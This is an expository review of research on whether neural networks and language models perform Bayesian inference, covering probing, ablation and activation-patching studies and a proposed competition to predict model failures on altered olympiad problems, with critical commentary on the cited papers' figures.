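Suppose the network sees 2 → 5, 9 → 12 and 14 → 1. All three pairs fit the rule "add 3". A random matching would fit some rotation this well in only one case out of 15 × 14 = 210, so the probability of a rotation is 210/211, or 0.995. If the next input is 6, the best prediction puts nearly all the probability on 9, while a uniform prediction over the 13 unused outputs would give it only 1/13. The best prediction has an entropy of 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for the uniform one.

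When the tokens were ordinary numbers, a transformer with 2.8 million weights had an average error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million had an error of 0.005 bits. Dalal and colleagues then gave the symbols new names in every sequence and listed their order at the start of the prompt, and the error rose to 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million weights did little better, with an error of 1.17 bits.

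To find the cause, they trained networks on parts of the task. One learned to translate the new names into numbers with 100% accuracy. Another had to translate a name, add a number and translate the result back, and was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When the new names stayed the same in all sequences, the error on the full task fell to 0.009 bits. The networks could therefore learn to add with any labels whose meanings stayed fixed, but not with labels that each prompt redefined.

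Internal tests also showed that a network with 25 million weights was not using the information it needed from the list of names. Later positions gave the list 35.8% of their attention, almost exactly the 36.0% it would have received if they had attended equally to everything. Scrambling or deleting the list did not change the error.

This failure is relevant to general reasoning, which requires a model to combine two steps it can already do when a new problem needs both. But these small networks were trained on a single task and had to answer immediately. A large language model that can write out the translation might succeed.

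The networks did much better with rules that depend only on how symbols relate to each other. In one task, the alternative to a random matching was a rule that pairs symbols off, so that if A leads to D, D leads to A. The smallest network had an error of 0.009 bits even when every sequence used new names. It only had to find the current symbol among earlier outputs and return the input that went with it, which suits attention heads. The networks could also distinguish these rules from ones that cycle symbols in groups of three, although neither kind is a special case of the other.

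Dalal and colleagues anticipate the objection that a network might be "just counting constraints" on these tasks. They reply that Bayesian comparison consists of counting how many rules of each kind still fit. This seems right, since a network that kept the right counts would be computing the intermediate quantities the problem requires. But accurate predictions do not show where the network keeps those counts or whether it has them in any recognisable form.

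### The same patterns in ordinary language models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for the same internal patterns in models trained on ordinary text, including versions of Pythia, Phi, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Nobody can calculate exact posteriors for ordinary text, so they used an artificial task for the behavioural test. Each prompt contained up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to label. They compared the entropy of the model's prediction with a value calculated from Bayes' rule.

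The average difference ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and was much larger than in the small networks. In four of the five models tested, position along one direction in the last layer had a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80 with the Bayesian entropy. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, the correlation was only 0.03.

One of Agarwal and colleagues' controls does not support the Bayesian account as they think it does. When they shuffled the labels within each prompt, most of the pattern disappeared. They had expected this because, they argued, shuffled labels carry no evidence. But the posterior in their formula depends only on how many labels are positive and how many are negative. Shuffling changes neither number, so a model that followed the formula would have responded the same way to both versions.

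The researchers then tested whether Pythia-410M uses the direction that tracks uncertainty. If v is a list of values and u is that direction, with a length of 1, they replaced v with

v′ = v − (v·u)u

For example, removing the direction u = (1, 0) from v = (3, 4) leaves v′ = (0, 4). When the researchers removed the direction at five layers at once, the correlation between the model's position along it and the model's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07. But the calibration error and the correlation with the Bayesian entropy changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions instead slightly improved calibration.

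The fall from 0.27 to 0.07 is expected, because the formula removes the component that the correlation measures. More importantly, the model's behaviour hardly changed. A probe could read uncertainty from this direction, but the model's calibrated behaviour did not specifically depend on it. Agarwal and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest that the model spreads information about its uncertainty over many directions. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it removed only one direction per layer.

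Their claim about keys is weaker still. They measured how close to perpendicular the directions in each model's key weights are, using the average absolute cosine. This is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. Long random lists of numbers are nearly perpendicular anyway. For lists of d random numbers, the expected value is about

√(2 / (πd))

The table applies this formula from the paper to three of its models.

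| Model | Numbers per list (d) | Expected for random lists | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 0.016 | 0.034 to 0.051 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.018 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

In all three models, the trained keys are further from perpendicular than random ones. They measure 0.034 to 0.18, where lower values are closer to perpendicular. The paper states a random baseline of 0.02 to 0.04, which is somewhat higher than its formula gives, but the trained keys are no better than that baseline either. It reports a 2- to 10-fold improvement by comparing the trained models mainly with a much higher baseline of about 0.35 to 0.45, which it attributes to untrained models in one place and to random matrices in another. Training may well have made the keys more perpendicular than they were at the start, but this is not evidence of a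 special structure for separating hypotheses.

The formula also weakens the finding for the small matching network. The network's keys had an average cosine of 0.052, against a reported 0.082 for random lists of 192 numbers. The formula gives 0.058 for random lists of that length, so the keys' average is about 10% below random, not 37% as reported.

Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. For prompts on mixed subjects, it reports in one place that a single direction accounts for 79.6% of the variation in Pythia-410M's values, and in another that the share is 12% to 25%. The intervention seems to be the paper's most useful result, because it tested whether the model uses the pattern.

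### Flight recommendations

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes a more realistic task with an exact answer, devised by Linlu Qiu and colleagues. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and is then told which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user has a fixed weight for every feature, from −1 (strongly prefers low values) to 1 (strongly prefers high values), and chooses the flight with the highest total of weight times feature value.

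If a user picks a cheap, long flight over an expensive, short one, a strong preference for low prices becomes more likely and a strong preference for short flights less likely. A program that Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian assistant keeps probabilities for the possible preference weights and updates them after each choice. By the last round, it recommended the right flight 81% of the time. Ordinary language models often stopped improving after the first round. People improved more than most of the models but did not reach the assistant's accuracy.

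Qiu and colleagues then trained models in two ways. One set learned to copy the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. The other learned to give the user's true choice, which an adviser could not always have known. Copying the assistant worked better. Van Steenkiste and Linzen report that the improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

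Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of these models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. They mainly compared two versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, one trained on the assistant's recommendations and the other on the true choices. They set four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker: it must act like one, represent the right beliefs, use those beliefs, and turn them into choices correctly.

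### Acting and representing

In the behavioural test, the assistant-trained model made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the answer-trained model did so 69% of the time. The original Gemma was near the 33% expected from guessing. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as expected if they treated the user's choices as exchangeable.

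When the assistant-trained model gave a different recommendation from the assistant, it put on average 52% of its probability on the assistant's second choice and 17% on the assistant's last choice. The answer-trained model put 48% on the second choice and 26% on the last. The assistant-trained model's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the assistant's (0.61, compared with 0.30 for the answer-trained model).

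Both models gave their chosen flight a much higher probability than the assistant did, about 0.73 compared with 0.46. This does not show that the models were overconfident, because the assistant's 0.46 is not a forecast of how often it will be right, and the assistant is right much more often than that. It uses a fixed formula to turn its estimates of how much the user will like each flight into probabilities, and this formula gives similar flights similar probabilities.

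For the second requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the assistant's beliefs about each of the four weights. They measured the probes' error with the KL divergence, the measure of extra loss used in the coin experiments. A probe that gave every possible weight the same probability would have an error of about 0.66. After four rounds, the error was 0.25 for the assistant-trained model and 0.40 for the answer-trained one. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers, from about layer 15 of 42. The same method recovered far less from the original Gemma, which suggests that training put the information there.

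However, how accurately a probe read a model's beliefs on a particular question did not predict how closely the model's recommendation matched the assistant's. The model may still use those beliefs. A small error in them can change the choice if two flights suit the user almost equally well, while a large error may not change it if one flight is much better than the rest. To find out whether the model uses its beliefs, the researchers had to change them.

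### Changing the beliefs

Suppose a researcher wants to make the model believe that the user likes short flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They found the 500 training examples in which the assistant was most confident of that preference, and averaged the model's activations on them to get a list v for each layer.
2. They ran the model on a new conversation up to the last round. At the user's latest feedback and the next 32 tokens, they replaced the activations h in eight layers with h′ = 0.5h + 0.5v.
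3. They gave the Bayesian assistant the same belief directly and noted whether its recommendation changed.
4. They checked whether the model's recommendation changed in the same cases and to the same flight.

The score is the average of the model's accuracy on cases where the recommendation should change and its accuracy on cases where it should stay the same. A model that never changed its answer would score 0.5. The assistant-trained model scored 0.77 and the answer-trained model 0.52. Mixing in random activations of the same size had almost no effect, so the disturbance alone cannot explain the result.

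When the intervention failed on the assistant-trained model, the model had usually kept its old recommendation. When it did switch, it chose the right flight about 84% of the time. The same intervention had no useful effect in the upper layers, although a probe could still decode the belief there. The model therefore seems to use this information in the middle layers and only retain it in the upper ones.

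This is much better evidence than the probes provide, but it still calls for caution. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers, tokens and strength of the intervention to suit the assistant-trained model, whose score ranged from 0.54 to 0.87 across the settings they tried. The answer-trained model's score of 0.52 may therefore partly reflect settings that did not suit it. They also repeated the experiment on other models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. The intervention had some effect on Llama 3.1 but almost none on Qwen 2.5, although in both families the assistant-trained version behaved more like the assistant.

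Third, a recommendation does not require a full set of probabilities. To find the flight the user is likely to prefer, the Bayesian assistant needs only the average of each weight. If it assigns equal probability to a price weight of −1 and a price weight of 0, it will make the same recommendation as if it assigned all its probability to −0.5. The two beliefs differ only in how they should change after the user's next choice. Because the intervention measured only the last recommendation, its result cannot show whether the model represents uncertainty about the weights or stores a single best guess for each. In the matching task, too, the right prediction requires much less than the full posterior.

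### From belief to choice

To test the last requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues exchanged beliefs between the two models. With beliefs from the assistant-trained model, the answer-trained model's score in the intervention test rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The assistant-trained model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when it was given the answer-trained model's beliefs. The assistant-trained model therefore seems both to have better beliefs and to use them better, since its beliefs alone did not bring the other model up to its level. Putting the same beliefs into the original Gemma had almost no effect.

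They also put the beliefs their probes had read into the formula the Bayesian assistant uses to choose a flight. If the formula does much better than the model with these beliefs, the model is failing to use information it has. The table shows how often the formula's choices and the model's own choices matched the assistant's.

| Model | Training | Model's own choice | Formula with the model's beliefs |
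|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Assistant's recommendations | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 | True choices | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 | Assistant's recommendations | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 | True choices | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Assistant's recommendations | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 | True choices | 0.68 | 0.74 |

For Gemma and Llama, the formula improved only slightly on the assistant-trained models but much more on the answer-trained ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training on the assistant's recommendations makes a model as Bayesian as its beliefs allow. The Qwen results do not support this, because the formula improved on both versions by about the same amount.

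Even for Gemma, "as its beliefs allow" refers only to the beliefs that a linear probe could read. A better probe might find more accurate beliefs, which would mean that the model uses less of what it represents than it appears to. Similar scores also do not mean that the model calculates in the same way as the formula. The formula runs outside the model, and Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the model gets from beliefs to a choice.

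Another experiment restricted which parts of the conversation the model could attend to. If the model updates its beliefs after every round, it should still perform well when each recommendation can draw only on the latest feedback. If it combines all the evidence at the end, it should still perform well when feedback cannot flow between earlier rounds but the final recommendation can draw on all of it. The first restriction lowered agreement with the assistant from 84% to 56%, and the second lowered it to 68%. The model seems closer to combining everything at the end, though it does not do exactly that.

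### Why the evidence gets weaker

Tsvilodub and colleagues judge that both trained versions of Gemma meet the first two requirements, but that only the version trained on the assistant's recommendations meets the last two, and only partly. One reason is that the later requirements are harder to satisfy, since a model can give the right recommendation without representing the right beliefs, or represent those beliefs without using them.

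The later tests are also more likely to miss what they are meant to detect. Comparing recommendations required no assumptions about the model's internals. A probe works only if the belief has a simple enough form at the position where the researchers look, and an intervention works only if they also change enough tokens and layers by the right amount. The test of how beliefs become choices uses the probe's output, so any errors in that output carry over. A model may fail one of the later tests because it lacks the ability or because the researchers looked in the wrong place.

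The score of 0.77 in the later tests is better evidence than the 84% agreement that Gemma uses a representation of the user's preferences, because the researchers changed the representation and predicted the effect. But Gemma had special training for one task with a known solution, so the score does not show that language models generally work this way.

### Predicting failures on changed problems

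If a study of a model's internals has correctly identified how the model solves problems, it should help predict where the model will fail. Researchers have begun to test whether it does. Huang and colleagues (2025) look for signs in a model's internal circuitry that its abilities will generalise, and Li and colleagues (2025) look for them in its attention patterns. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) cites both works in proposing a competition on this question.

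The competition uses problems like those in mathematical olympiads. Entrants receive a problem, a model that answers it correctly, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still answer most of the changed versions correctly. For example, one problem gives the three side lengths of a triangle and asks for another length in the figure. Štefánik and colleagues wrote the solution as a short program, so they can substitute new side lengths and calculate the new answer automatically. This extends the method of *GSM-Symbolic* to much harder problems.

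They plan to use 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and at least eight strong models. Thirty of the problems will remain secret for the final test, which gives about 240 cases with eight models. If those cases were independent, the standard error of an entrant's accuracy would be about 3 percentage points. It would probably be larger, because many cases share the same problem.

The proposal was written before the competition opened, so its only results for entries come from two trial methods that the organisers ran on one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A probe that read the activations at the end of the question predicted correctly 58% of the time. A method that used signals of the model's confidence while it wrote its chain of thought was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

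On these figures, confidence predicts failures better than a simple probe of the activations does. But the probe used only the model's state before it began to write, while the confidence method could use the whole solution. The margins of error, about 8 and 10 percentage points, also overlap. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same stretch of text.

The organisers count a model as robust on a problem unless it fails on most of the changed versions, and plan to leave out unclear cases. This makes the task precise but defines sound reasoning entirely by behaviour, so a model with a shortcut broad enough to cover all the changes would count as robust. The competition can therefore show whether internal evidence predicts how a model will behave on changed problems, but showing that a model reached its answers through the steps in the organisers' programs would require looking for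 those steps inside it. The programs would help, because each lists intermediate quantities that a researcher could try to find and change in the model.
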